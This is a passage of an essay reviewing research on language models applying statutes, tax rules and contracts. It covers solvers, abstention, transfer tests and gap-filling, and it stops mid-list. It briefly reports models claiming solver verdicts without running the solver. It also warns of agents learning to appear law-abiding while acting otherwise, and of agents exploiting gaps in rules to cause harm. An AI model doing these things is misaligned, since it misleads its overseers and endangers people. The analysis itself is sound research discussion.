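Worked examples clearly improve translations, whichever way the model uses them. These percentages fit a test of 40 returns better than the 51 that the paper describes, so a difference of one or two returns means little. Han and colleagues caution that matching a finite set of returns doesn't prove that the program matches the rules for every taxpayer. Their test also leaves out the harder problem of recognizing when the form gives no answer, because the sample returns give an expected value for each box.

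### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A solver uses only the premises in the program, while a language model may add plausible ones of its own. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) measured this difference on confidentiality agreements. Each of 610 examples pairs a clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause proves the statement, contradicts it or does neither. One clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't prove that the information may be used only for purposes *stated in the agreement*, because the parties may have disclosed it for a purpose the agreement doesn't mention.

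Five models answered directly and also translated the examples into logic for the solver Z3. The table gives two kinds of error as shares of all examples.

| Model | Accepts an unproved statement: model → solver | Misses a proved statement: model → solver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% → 3.9% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% → 1.1% | 9.8% → 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% → 8.2% | 6.5% → 18.1% |
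| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% → 12.6% | 1.3% → 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% → 11.3% | 4.2% → 27.3% |

With the solver, every model accepted fewer unproved statements and missed more proved ones. Only Claude became more accurate overall, from 63.1% to 74.5%. Some of the apparent caution probably comes from code that failed, because the solver's correct answers and errors of every kind add up to only 77% to 94% of the examples, depending on the model. The rest presumably produced no usable verdict.

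Wang and colleagues use the label "neutral" both for a clause that is irrelevant and for one that needs a further premise. Catala's empty result has the same ambiguity, since it covers both the bicycle and the missing due date. Models told to run the solver sometimes reported a verdict without running it, so a developer who wants the solver's answer should run it outside the model.

### Refusing when the program fails

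In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) treated a failed program as a reason to refuse to answer. They used the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), a dataset built on nine sections of the American federal tax code. Its creators edited the sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous, wrote 376 cases, and translated everything by hand into Prolog, a language for logical rules. Jurayj and colleagues used the 100 cases that ask how much tax somebody owes, and counted an answer as right if it matched the correct amount to the nearest dollar.

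A model could calculate the tax directly from the text, or it could write a Prolog program containing the relevant rules and facts for a separate engine to run. If the program failed, returned something in the wrong form or ran for more than ten seconds, the system refused to answer. In a stricter version, the system also refused unless two independent attempts gave the same amount.

Jurayj and colleagues then estimated what each system would cost its users:

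estimated cost = (1 ÷ *N*) × (cost of case 1 + … + cost of case *N*)

| Outcome of a case | Cost |
|---|---|
| The system refuses | $270 |
| It overstates the tax | The amount overstated |
| It understates the tax by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the true amount | 20% of the amount understated |
| Anything else | $0 |

The $270 is the tax authority's estimate of what an average American spends on filing. The 20% is the legal penalty for a substantial understatement. If the true tax is $20,000, an answer of $21,000 costs $1,000 and an answer of $10,000 costs $2,000, but an answer of $16,000 costs nothing. Unlike the earlier fixed penalty *c*, the cost under this formula depends on the size and direction of the mistake, and many understatements cost nothing, just like a correct answer.

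GPT-5 had these results, with 90% confidence intervals for the cost:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 ± 288 |
| Direct, two attempts agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 ± 270 |
| Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 ± 29 |
| Direct and Prolog agree | 46 | 6 | 48 | $138 ± 26 |
| Prolog, two attempts agree | 31 | 5 | 64 | $180 ± 23 |

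Prolog lowered the estimated cost from $299 for GPT-5's direct answers to $123, although it produced 23 fewer right answers. Refusing every case would cost $270, which is less than the estimate for direct answers. But the interval for direct answers runs from about $11 to $588, probably because a few very large errors dominate the average, so the true saving from Prolog could be much larger or nonexistent.

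Refusals account for $92 of the $123. The other $31 comes from wrong answers, which cost about $240 each through Prolog, compared with about $1,250 each for direct answers. Prolog therefore helped mainly by avoiding expensive mistakes. When it gave an answer, it was right 80% of the time, only slightly more often than direct answers, at 76%. Asking GPT-5 the same question twice produced fewer wrong answers and fewer refusals than Prolog did, so it would be the better method if every mistake cost the same.

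The benefit also varied by model. OpenAI's o3 got 56 cases right when it answered directly, at an estimated cost of $6,432 per case. When it used Prolog, it got 75 right and 15 wrong and refused 10, which reduced the estimated cost to $47 per case.

Results improved further when the model received the hand-made translation of the statutes and five similar cases as examples, so that it had to translate only the new facts. GPT-5 then got 86 right and 9 wrong and refused 5, at an average cost of $15.78. Jurayj and colleagues' discussion attributes the $15.78 to a system that requires two matching answers, but their detailed results list it for a single attempt and $29.28 for two. The arithmetic supports the detailed results, since 5 refusals add $13.50 to the average and 10 add $27. Requiring two matching answers therefore cost more than it saved with GPT-5, but with GPT-4.1 it reduced the estimated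 cost from $248 to $40.

*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) also found that formal rules help with SARA's tax calculations. The system turned the statute into defined concepts and rules once, then reused them for every case. Models without special reasoning training averaged 76.4% accuracy with the system and 18.8% without it.

All of this concerns applying the law, because SARA's statutes have no intended gaps and every case has a right answer. Each refusal by Jurayj and colleagues' system is therefore a false abstention as far as the law is concerned. A refusal may still be sensible when the model can't produce a working program or a consistent answer, but that is a limit of the model. The cost formula reflects this by assigning a cost of $270 to every refusal, with no credit for recognising that a statute leaves a question open.

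If a driver asked such a system when to pay the fine, a faithful program would return no date, and the system would refuse. It would also refuse if the program had a misplaced bracket. A system for statutes should therefore record the reason for each refusal. After a syntax error or a timeout, it should try again. If the program runs but finds no definition for a date that S5 mentions, a lawyer should check whether the translator missed a section or the council never wrote one.

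## Does the training carry over to provisions the model has not seen?

A developer can train on only a small share of the world's statutes, and legislatures keep amending those. A model trained on the park by-law may learn to check whether a text supplies everything it refers to, or it may only learn that S5 has no due date. The difference doesn't show until somebody changes the question, and there are at least four ways to change it:

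| Test | Applying a rule | Recognising a gap |
|---|---|---|
| New facts under a known statute | May a motorcycle enter at 3 pm? | A lorry driver broke S4. When must he pay? |
| Altered numbers in a known statute | S2 now starts at 10 am. May a car enter at 9 am? | The fine in S5 is now 80. When is it due? |
| A new statute | A library by-law bans all drinks except water. May a reader bring in coffee? | The library charges a late fee "at the rate in the schedule", and there is no schedule. How much is the fee? |
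| A new legal system | The park is in a country where the later section always prevails. May the café's lorry enter on a market day? | The park is in a country where every fine is due within 30 days unless a by-law says otherwise. When must the driver pay? |

In the first test, a model can succeed by remembering the by-law. In the second, remembering the old numbers can lead it to a wrong answer. The third changes the whole text but keeps the surrounding law the same. The fourth changes the surrounding law, which can resolve a conflict or fill a gap. In the bottom row, for example, the café's lorry may not enter, and the driver has 30 days to pay.

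### Invented statutes

The cleanest way to run the third test is to invent the statute, because no model can have memorised it. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested text-davinci-003, the most capable version of GPT-3, on invented statutes. On the American tax questions in SARA, the model beat the best published results but made several kinds of clear error. Its knowledge of the real tax code behind those questions was also imperfect, so it might have been confusing remembered law with the text in the prompt.

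The researchers then wrote simple synthetic statutes and asked straightforward questions about them. GPT-3 did poorly on these too, which can't be explained by a faulty memory of the tax code. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the result doesn't measure what current models can do.

### Changing the numbers in a real statute

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) ran the first and second tests on 12 existing models, without training any. They had GPT-5.2 change the numbers in SARA's statutes, both in the text and in the hand-written Prolog version, and checked the new rules by hand. They also changed the numbers in the cases by up to 30%, then reran the Prolog programs to get the new correct answers. They call the resulting collection SARA+.

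The models had to do one of two tasks. In one, they judged whether a claim involving a number followed from the statute and the facts. In the other, they calculated somebody's tax to the nearest dollar. Each model either answered directly or only translated the facts into Prolog. GPT-5 had these percentages right:

| Task and method | Original | New facts | New rules | New rules and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
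| Judging a claim, direct | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| Judging a claim, Prolog | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Calculating the tax, direct | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| Calculating the tax, Prolog | 83 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute much of the fall in the first row to contamination, meaning that the models had met SARA's questions during training. They tested for this with a quiz in which a model has to pick the exact wording of a SARA question from five options. At first, four of the options are copies with a few words replaced by synonyms and the fifth is "none of these". This round shows which positions the model tends to pick. The researchers then put the original in a position that the model rarely picks and calculate

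contamination = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the model picks the original, and *p*ₑ is how often it picked the same position in the first round. A model that chose option B 10% of the time when B was a copy and 91% of the time when B was the original would score 90%. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5% and GPT-4o at least 24.5%. Models that scored higher on the quiz tended to do better on the original claims.

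The quiz is decent evidence that some models have seen SARA. It doesn't show that they answer from memory, because a model can recognise a question without recalling the answer. Newer models also tend to be better at tax law, so the two scores could rise together for that reason alone. Kordjamshidi and colleagues accept that the correlation doesn't establish a cause, which is why they built SARA+. They don't report a quiz score for GPT-5.

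Few of the correct tax amounts can have come from memory, because accuracy fell only slightly when the numbers changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80% to 77% with new rules, and to 74% with new rules and facts. Averaged over all 12 models, accuracy with new rules fell from 58% to 56% when the models calculated directly, and from 83% to 80% when they calculated through Prolog.

The larger drop on claims is therefore puzzling, since a model that can calculate an amount should be able to check a claim about it. One cause is that the researchers wrote the false claims for the new facts by changing the correct amount by about 1–5%. If the true tax is $20,000, the claim might be $20,600. A model that makes a small error, or treats a close figure as correct, will accept the claim regardless of what it remembers.

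This can't explain the fall from 98% to 85% on the version that changed the rules but kept the original cases. All 12 models scored between 80% and 85% on that version, although GPT-5 calculated 77% of the taxes correctly under the new rules and GPT-4o only 20%. Models of such different ability may score almost the same because they all fail on the same questions, which could be unusually hard or have wrong labels. If the altered text and the altered code disagree anywhere, a model that reads the text correctly is marked wrong and the Prolog system is marked right, because the labels come from the same code. The researchers checked only a subset of the new cases by hand and don't report which questions the models missed.

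Weaker models judged claims more accurately than GPT-5 when both rules and facts changed. GPT-4.1 judged 84% of those claims correctly, compared with 73% for GPT-5, but it calculated only 32% of the taxes correctly, compared with GPT-5's 74%. Scores on claims are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can apply altered rules.

The steady 95% with Prolog is also weak evidence that the method carries over to new statutes, because the researchers supplied the new rules already coded and GPT-5 never had to read them. With new rules and old facts, its task was exactly the same as before. A developer with a new statute would first need somebody to translate it into Prolog, and the translation could be wrong. On claims that need no arithmetic, such as whether somebody counts as a dependant, GPT-5 got 90% right when it answered directly and 81% through Prolog. Rewording the facts hardly changed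 either figure.

SARA+ gives fairly good evidence that a strong model can calculate with altered numbers in a familiar statute. But it changed only numbers and dates, and left every condition, exception and cross-reference in place. In the park example, this is like moving the start of S2 from 8 am to 10 am. Changing "means" to "includes" in S1 makes the bicycle an unclear case. SARA+ couldn't test a change like that, because the models had to choose between "entailment" and "contradiction".

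### What three privacy and AI laws taught a model about other law

To test whether *training* carries over, researchers have to train a model on some laws and test it on others. Hu, Li and colleagues provide some evidence from a version of OpenThinker-7B they trained on the GDPR, HIPAA and the EU AI Act. Their main test used other cases under the same three laws, so it belongs in the first row of the opening table.

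The next test was LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks that were not part of the training. The scores are balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight regardless of how often it is the correct one.

| LegalBench tasks | OpenThinker-7B | After legal fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 83.58% | 88.45% | 88.83% |
| Issue | 65.29% | 69.12% | 69.22% |
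| Rhetorical | 77.85% | 79.45% | 79.54% |
| Rule | 55.14% | 61.98% | 61.88% |
| All tasks | 63.54% | 69.67% | 72.52% |

The overall gain is 8.98 points, but no category in the table gained more than 6.74. Reinforcement learning added 2.85 points overall but almost nothing in any of the four categories. The rest of the gain must come from tasks outside these categories. Hu, Li and colleagues give no separate scores for those tasks, and we can't tell whether they involve applying an unfamiliar rule to facts.

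The legal training started from OpenThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on maths and programming, and that earlier fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model's reading of legal cases. Hu, Li and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about who had sent, received or been the subject of information in a case. Qwen got 72.17% right, OpenThinker 60.69%, and the legally trained model 75.33%. The legally trained model therefore scored 14.64 points higher than OpenThinker but only 3.16 higher than Qwen. There is no LegalBench score for Qwen, so some of the 8.98-point gain on that benchmark may also be ability that Qwen already had.

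Scores on a general knowledge test support the same interpretation. They rose by about two points, as much in science and maths as in other subjects. Data protection law doesn't teach science or maths, so the training probably improved something general, such as how the model gets from its reasoning to an answer. OpenThinker's responses to the compliance questions were also more than twice as long as the trained model's (1,424 tokens on average, against 595). The researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens, so some of OpenThinker's may have been cut off.

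A test on Chinese law comes closest to the fourth row of the opening table. The trained model scored 6.60 points higher than OpenThinker at predicting criminal charges and 9.24 points higher at predicting prison terms. Hu, Li and colleagues chose these two tasks from the 20 in the benchmark. The results suggest that training on a few laws doesn't stop a model from handling others, but they don't show that the model learned to keep within a statute's wording.

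### From Victorian crime to American housing

Franzone and colleagues tested transfer between legal systems more directly. After training models to judge answers about Victorian criminal law, they gave them two sets of American questions, each with the passage needed to answer it:

- 500 yes-or-no questions on state housing law, each with an excerpt from a statute
- 117 multiple-choice questions from the bar examination, each with a passage of case law

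The models had to score the right answer above a wrong one, so guessing would earn 50%.

| Model | Housing: before → after | Bar examination: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2% → 70.4% | 56.4% → 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8% → 55.4% | 54.7% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% → 53.0% | 60.7% → 61.5% |

Only Ministral's 16.2-point gain on housing is clearly more than chance. Its 4.3-point gain on the bar examination amounts to five questions. The smaller Qwen model learned from the training, since its score on general questions held back for testing rose from 54.3% to 67.9%, but very little of this improvement carried over to American law.

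Ministral's improvement on housing has a peculiar history. Before training, it scored "yes" above "no" for almost every question.

| Correct answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100% right | 60.7% right |
| No | 0.3% right | 74.2% right |

After training, the model gets about two in five of the "yes" questions wrong, whereas it used to get them all right. Losing its tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole gain, because a model that chose at random would also lack that tendency and would score 50%. The trained model prefers "yes" for 60.7% of the questions where that is correct and for 25.8% of the others, so it can distinguish between them to some extent.

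The untrained model may have been able to do some of this already. Perhaps it always gave "yes" the highest score, but by a wider margin when the statute supported that answer. A researcher could check by subtracting a fixed amount from every "yes" score, which would remove the bias without any training. If the untrained model then got 60% right, most of the apparent transfer would come from correcting that bias. Franzone and colleagues don't report such a check.

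The figures for "yes" and "no" questions also don't quite fit the overall result. Since the untrained model nearly always says yes and scores 54.2%, about 54% of the correct answers should be "yes". Weighted by that share, the trained model's two figures average about 67%, not the reported 70.4%. The two figures and the overall score may come from different runs, but the overall gain could be nearer 13 points than 16.

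Training on Victorian law may not have caused the gain either. The training mix contained 1,600 general preference pairs and 940 legal ones, and Franzone and colleagues report American results only for the full mix. The general pairs alone might have produced the same gain. Training separately on each kind of pair would settle this with little compute.

The American results support the claim that grounding partly transfers but not that abstention does, although Franzone and colleagues describe them as evidence of both. Every American question came with the passage that answers it, and the models always compared a right answer with a wrong one. No response in either set was a refusal, so a model that had come to refuse far too often would not have scored any lower.

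### Teaching a model that a rule has a limit

Training can also carry over too well. If a model learns to follow whatever rule is in its prompt, it may apply the next rule to cases outside its scope, such as the bicycle under S2. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, found this kind of over-extension outside law. (They speak of a rule's "jurisdiction", by which they mean its scope rather than a legal system.)

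Their test has 3,500 prompts based on 700 false theories. Each prompt presents a theory, gives worked examples that follow it, and then asks a question about the real world. In one, somebody calculates the force on an object from its final speed instead of its change in speed. When a 4 kg object goes from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds, the theory gives 24 newtons and physics gives 8. The question asks for the actual force, so the correct answer is 8. The score is

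answers that match reality ÷ (answers that match reality + answers that match the theory)

Li and colleagues compared their training method, J-ICL, with two existing ones, MetaICL and Symbol Tuning. The existing methods train a model to work out a rule from examples and follow it. J-ICL also includes training examples where the demonstrated rule doesn't apply. In one prompt, the model sees letter counts that are all one too high, is told that this is a private proposal that hasn't replaced ordinary counting, and is asked for an ordinary count.

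| Model | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.66% | 22.89% | 26.40% | 27.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.51% | 24.26% | 9.77% | 33.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12% | 22.32% | 8.30% | 36.87% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.50% | 4.28% | 20.25% | 43.33% |

Both existing methods made every model more likely to follow the false theory, in some cases by a lot. J-ICL reduced this tendency in three of the four models, on theories none of them had seen in training, but even the best of them followed the theory more often than reality.

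The examples outside the rule's scope mattered most. Without them, Qwen3-8B scored 17.25%, worse than before training. When the researchers kept all the examples but stopped training on matching ones together, the score was 32.66%, close to the full method's 33.95%. In the park example, this suggests that a developer should include plenty of questions about bicycles and cars at 9 pm, and needn't worry too much about their order in training.

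Li and colleagues tested whether the trained Qwen3-8B had learned to distrust any rule described as private. They described the same rule as private in one prompt and official in another, while stating in both that it governed the question. The model gave the same answer to both versions in 96.77% of cases, so the label alone evidently had little effect, although matching answers can both be wrong.

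To use this method on statutes, a developer would need to change the training data. In J-ICL's data, the correct answer always follows the ordinary rule, whether or not the examples do. But a statute often sets an unusual rule that does apply. If a by-law defines "night" as 6 pm to 10 am, the model has to treat 9 am as night under that by-law. A model trained only to return to ordinary answers might not apply the definition. J-ICL did improve all four models on a separate test of learning rules from examples, so it doesn't seem to have made them reject unfamiliar rules in general. A developer should still include both unusual provisions that apply and ordinary ones that don't in the training data.

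The legal task is also harder because nothing takes S2's place when it doesn't apply to the bicycle, whereas the model already knows the physics that applies when the false theory doesn't. The model has to say that S2 does not prohibit the bicycle, without looking for some other reason to keep it out.

### Transfer of abstention

No published study appears to have trained a model on labelled gaps in statutes and then tested it on statutes it hadn't seen. The studies of trained models in this section cover the following:

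| Study | What was new in the test | Result on abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Hu, Li and colleagues | Facts, under the same three laws | None reported |
| Hu, Li and colleagues | Legal tasks of many kinds, and two tasks on Chinese law | None reported |
| Franzone and colleagues | Questions, from the same book on Victorian criminal law | Yes, for missing passages |
| Franzone and colleagues | The legal system | None, because no response was a refusal |

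None of these studies altered a statute the model had trained on, which would be an easy way to test whether its answers still depend on the text.

The closest thing to evidence that abstention transfers comes from the preference pairs. Training Ministral-8B on general pairs alone raised its score on the Victorian pairs by about eight points. Most Victorian pairs contain a refusal, so the model probably got better at judging refusals about unfamiliar law. But those refusals are all about passages missing from the prompt, not gaps in the law itself.

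The training may carry over better for some kinds of doubt than for others. To find the missing due date, a model has to notice that S5 refers to something, search the other sections for it, and report that it isn't there. The same steps would find the library's missing schedule, so this skill could carry over to a new statute. Checking whether two sections give opposite results is equally general. Training on the three-wheeled cabin seems less likely to carry over, since knowing that readers disagree about "motor car" doesn't help much with "landscaping" or "floor area".

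A new legal system is harder for all of the models. A model can read a park by-law correctly and still get the due date wrong if the country has a general 30-day rule that isn't in the prompt. More training on gaps in other countries' laws wouldn't supply that rule. The developer has to include in the prompt the local law for cases where statutes are silent or conflict, then test whether the model's answer changes when that law changes.

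## Should a model decline to fill gaps?

A driver who asks when to pay the fine wants a date, and a model could easily suggest a sensible one. The case for declining rests on three claims, each of which faces a serious objection. The claims concern who may make rules, what people can fairly expect, and how many users one model reaches.

### The case for declining

Institutions that answer to the public should make the rules. Kolt and colleagues point out that people can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, but have few such ways to influence AI training. If a popular model tells drivers that they have 30 days, its developer has in effect set a deadline for the town without any councillor voting for it.

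But declining doesn't send the question back to the council, because few drivers will write to a councillor. The date will come from whoever handles the fine next, perhaps a clerk or a debt collector, and nobody elected them either. A driver who gets a demand from the clerk knows who chose the date and can challenge it, whereas one who believes the date is in the by-law has no reason to object. So this argument rules out presenting an invented date as law, but not telling the driver what date to expect.

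An obligation without a legal basis also defeats people's expectations. Linna and Linna count legal certainty, meaning predictable and consistent outcomes, among the basic requirements of judging. A driver who reads all five sections and pays on day 40 has broken none of them. If a court later finds the payment ten days late, it is enforcing a deadline the driver could not have read there.

People also get their expectations from outside the text, though. If every other fine in the country is due in 30 days, most drivers will expect the same here, and the town will budget for it. Filling the gap with 30 days may then disappoint fewer people than leaving it open. This objection is strong for ordinary debts but weak for punishment, because the ban on analogy protects even a driver who expected the deadline.

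Finally, a model may repeat a wrong guess to everyone who asks, so it can mislead far more people than a lawyer advising one client. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) similarly argue that building AI systems that act on the law means being comfortable with "the automatic, large-scale execution" of interpretive choices.

However, a model that repeats the same reading also treats people alike, while ten clerks might give ten drivers ten different deadlines. A model that declines when it should answer repeats its mistake just as widely as one that fills a gap wrongly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised a stronger worry, that nobody can appeal against a model's reading.

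### Are there really gaps to leave open?

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller would question whether a model should aim to abstain where the law runs out. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart, he imagined a rule that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a delayed train has nodded off sitting upright. Another man has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Most people would rather fine the second man, even though only the first is asleep. Fuller concluded that we can't tell what a rule covers from its individual words alone, because we also have to ask what the rule is for.

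A developer who accepted this would put the council's reasons in the prompt and label each case by the result that serves them. The label for the memorial lorry would change to "not prohibited". The fast cyclist, now a clear case where the rule doesn't apply, would become debatable. The due date case would hardly change, since we can infer from the purpose of a fine that drivers should pay reasonably soon, but not whether they should have 14 days or 30.

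A defender of the text can reply that the dozing passenger troubles us only because the word "sleep" plainly covers him. The words therefore had a meaning before anyone considered their purpose, and sparing him means choosing to depart from them. Purposes can also be harder to establish than meanings. If S2 exists to keep children safe, it should keep out an electric car at noon, but if it exists to keep the air clean, it need not do so. S1 lists motor cars, so it covers the electric car whatever its purpose.

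Ronald Dworkin went further, arguing that judges still have law to apply when the rules run out. *The Model of Rules* (1967) discusses an American case in which a man murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. Read literally, the statutes on wills gave him the property, but the court refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are part of the law even if no legislature enacted them. He later argued that nearly every hard case in a developed legal system has a right answer, even if nobody can prove what it is.

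On this view, almost nothing would count as a gap. The best answer about the due date would be the one that the principles behind the town's law most strongly support, perhaps "within a reasonable time". Abstention would reflect the model's uncertainty rather than a gap in the law.

The defender can accept all of this and still object to the training target. A developer has to know the right answer to reward it, and lawyers who weigh principles differently will label the same question differently. Dworkin was also describing judges, who hear both sides and publish their reasons. Kolt and colleagues think AI systems can't yet reason well enough about justice and fairness to put his approach into practice, though they expect that to improve. Principles can also weigh against filling a gap, as the principle of fair warning can.

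### Predicting a missing contract term

Filling a gap looks less like making a rule if the rest of the document reveals what the missing term would have been. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested whether contracts reveal this in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took three real contracts from court files, hid one clause in each, and invented a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose the most likely outcome from four options.

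In one example, an agency arranged a concert for a rapper, who cancelled after a fall. The contract's hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if the concert didn't take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent.

| Reader | Chose the right outcome |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | Nearly 60% |
| Six language models, 20 runs each | 88.3% |

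The models were less accurate on the details. They correctly answered both the first question and a follow-up about the hidden clause's limits or the amount owed 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people. In 84 runs on a dispute over unsold bottles, the models correctly answered that the buyer had to pay, but they never chose the right price. In nearly all of those runs, they chose the price printed elsewhere in the contract.

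Arbel and Hoffman then tested how much the models relied on the contract's text. Given only the title, the models still got 68% right. Removing the text did not lower accuracy on two of the three contracts. The drop came from the concert contract, which had another section stating that "a cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." The clearest evidence that the text helps therefore comes from a contract that nearly stated the answer in two places.

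A larger test gives better evidence. Across 119 recent commercial contracts, the same models got 87% right. They scored 93.6% when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market default and 59.8% when it reversed the default. A model that only recited standard terms would have scored close to zero on the second group, so the models must have learned something from the surrounding text. (Another model sorted the clauses into the two groups, and Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as suggestive.)

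They note that about 60% on unusual deals still beats every group of people they tested, but those people read only the three original contracts, so the results are not directly comparable. In a separate test with yes-or-no questions, showing the contract raised accuracy on the hardest disputes from 26% to 49%, which is still no better than guessing.

All six models also got the same five contracts wrong, and on each of them at least four models gave the same wrong answer. A panel that followed its majority would have been wrong on all five and would have abstained on eight others, where no answer had a majority. When all six models chose the same answer, they were still usually right, on 87 of 89 contracts. Arbel and Hoffman would give unanimity substantial weight but would not treat it as decisive when a contract's terms are unconventional. The five clauses that every model missed all seem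 to have reversed a usual default.

Arbel and Hoffman conclude that true gaps in contracts are rarer than scholars suppose. They propose letting each side submit a model's prediction as evidence, but they don't want models to replace judges. Each side would disclose the model's version, the prompt and the settings so the other side can test the prediction. They also suggest that parties name a model in the contract before any dispute arises.

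### From contracts to by-laws

The parties had written the hidden clauses, so the test measured how well readers recover text missing from the prompt. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that they created these gaps themselves. They argue that terms the parties never wrote are probably about as predictable, but the experiment can't confirm this. They also exclude gaps left because the parties disagreed, since those parties had no shared intention to recover.

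Someone could run the same experiment on by-laws by hiding the deadline in each and asking models to predict it. If the models answered "30 days" and were right nine times in ten, that would show that councils tend to choose 30 days, but it wouldn't make a driver late under a by-law that sets no deadline.

The prediction counts for more in a contract because courts generally try to give the parties the deal they intended, so evidence of what both sides would have agreed is evidence of what they owe. Arbel and Hoffman observe that there is no comparable agreement about the goal of interpreting statutes. The councillors who passed S5 may have had different dates in mind, or left the date out to avoid an argument. The by-law also binds drivers who had no part in writing it, whereas a contract mostly binds the people who signed it.

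A civil court that has to choose a date could still use the method's prediction as one piece of evidence about what councils normally do. The method could also help with drafting. Arbel and Hoffman expect parties to run a draft contract through a model before signing, to see how it would fill each gap. A council could do the same with a draft by-law and add the missing date while it still has the authority.

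### Different jobs need different replies

The right response to a gap or conflict also depends on what the model is used for. The café's delivery on a market day, which S3 allows and S4 forbids, illustrates this.

| The model's job | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Advise the driver | Set out the argument for each section and the risk of a 50 fine |
| Process permits for the council | Send the application to an official, naming S3 and S4 |
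| Help a judge | Draft the reasons for each outcome, because the judge has to choose one |
| Arrange the delivery | Find a plan that is lawful on either reading, or ask and wait |

The judge's duty to decide doesn't pass to the model. Arbel and Hoffman say a judge who privately asks a model to fill a gap is like one who commissions an expert report that neither side can cross-examine. They think the judge should tell the parties beforehand which model and prompt the court intends to use.

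The last row is different because the agent has to decide whether to send the café's lorry into the park, whereas an adviser can stop after explaining the conflict. Waiting also has consequences, since the cakes may spoil. Sometimes the agent can avoid the doubtful case. Here it could deliver the day before, or send the cakes by pedal bicycle, which S2 doesn't prohibit.

Abstaining from a conclusion and abstaining from an act are therefore separate decisions, and an agent can combine them in four ways.

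| | Acts | Holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **States a legal conclusion** | Books a car trip through the park at 9 pm, which S2 does not prohibit | Refuses to send cyclists at full speed past a playground, although S2 does not prohibit it |
| **States none** | Pays the 50 today, without knowing the due date | Delays the market-day lorry and asks the council |

An agent's act and its statement of the law need separate scores. If a developer rewards only the act, an agent that pays at once gets full marks even if it wrongly tells the driver that the by-law requires payment within a week.

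### What agents should do when the law is unclear

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws in *Law-Following AI*. They use "agents" to mean systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. According to Lawfare's summary, such an agent would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

Under the proposal, the agent has to judge whether an act "runs an undue risk of violating the law", and should consult human lawyers in some situations. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want it to consult them about every legal question, because that would make it much less efficient. "Undue risk" works like the threshold for answering discussed earlier, in that the agent should be surer when a mistake would do more harm.

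To estimate that risk, the agent may have to predict how a court would resolve a conflict that the by-law leaves open, which it can do without claiming that the law is settled. If it thinks a court would probably side with S3, it might send the lorry and tell the café that a 50 fine is possible, though a more cautious developer would have the agent wait.

Kolt and colleagues look to agency law, the rules about people who act for others, which sometimes requires an agent to ask its principal for clarification. This helps when the principal's instructions are unclear. The café's owner can say whether the cakes can wait until tomorrow, but has no power to decide whether S3 prevails over S4. If the agent is unsure about the law, it has to ask the council or a lawyer.

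Neither proposal chooses a method of interpretation. Kolt and colleagues list text-based and purpose-based approaches as options for the designer, and the workshop left the same choice open. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that it could reward agents for appearing to follow the law rather than for following it. In the park example, an agent might learn to write a careful paragraph about S3 and S4 and then send the lorry anyway.

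### When silence looks like permission

An agent can also follow a by-law perfectly and still do harm. Suppose a courier firm tells an agent to get parcels across town as fast as possible. Because S1 omits bicycles, the agent routes 200 cyclists a day through the park at full speed. None of them breaks S2, but eventually one hits a child.

One mistake is to treat the by-law as the whole of the law. Riding that S2 does not prohibit may still be negligent or break a traffic law. But the harm doesn't depend on that mistake, because the route would be dangerous even if no law forbade it.

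Legislators can leave many things unregulated because few people would do them. Effort, embarrassment and conscience keep most cyclists from racing past a playground. Lawfare notes that AI agents by default lack many of the incentives that restrain people, such as fear of prison or a damaged reputation. An agent searching for the fastest route that isn't forbidden will tend to find one the local council didn't think to forbid, because nothing slows traffic there.

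The agent should report that S2 does not prohibit the route, and decline to take the route because it is dangerous. Training the agent to say that S2 covers bicycles would be an over-extension and would mislead every ordinary cyclist who asked. This approach fits Kolt and colleagues' description of following the law as a "lower bound" that other safeguards have to supplement.

### Plain refusal or a conditional answer

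For an adviser, the remaining choice is how much to say after finding a gap. Two replies to the driver are possible:

- **Plain refusal:** "The by-law does not say when you must pay."
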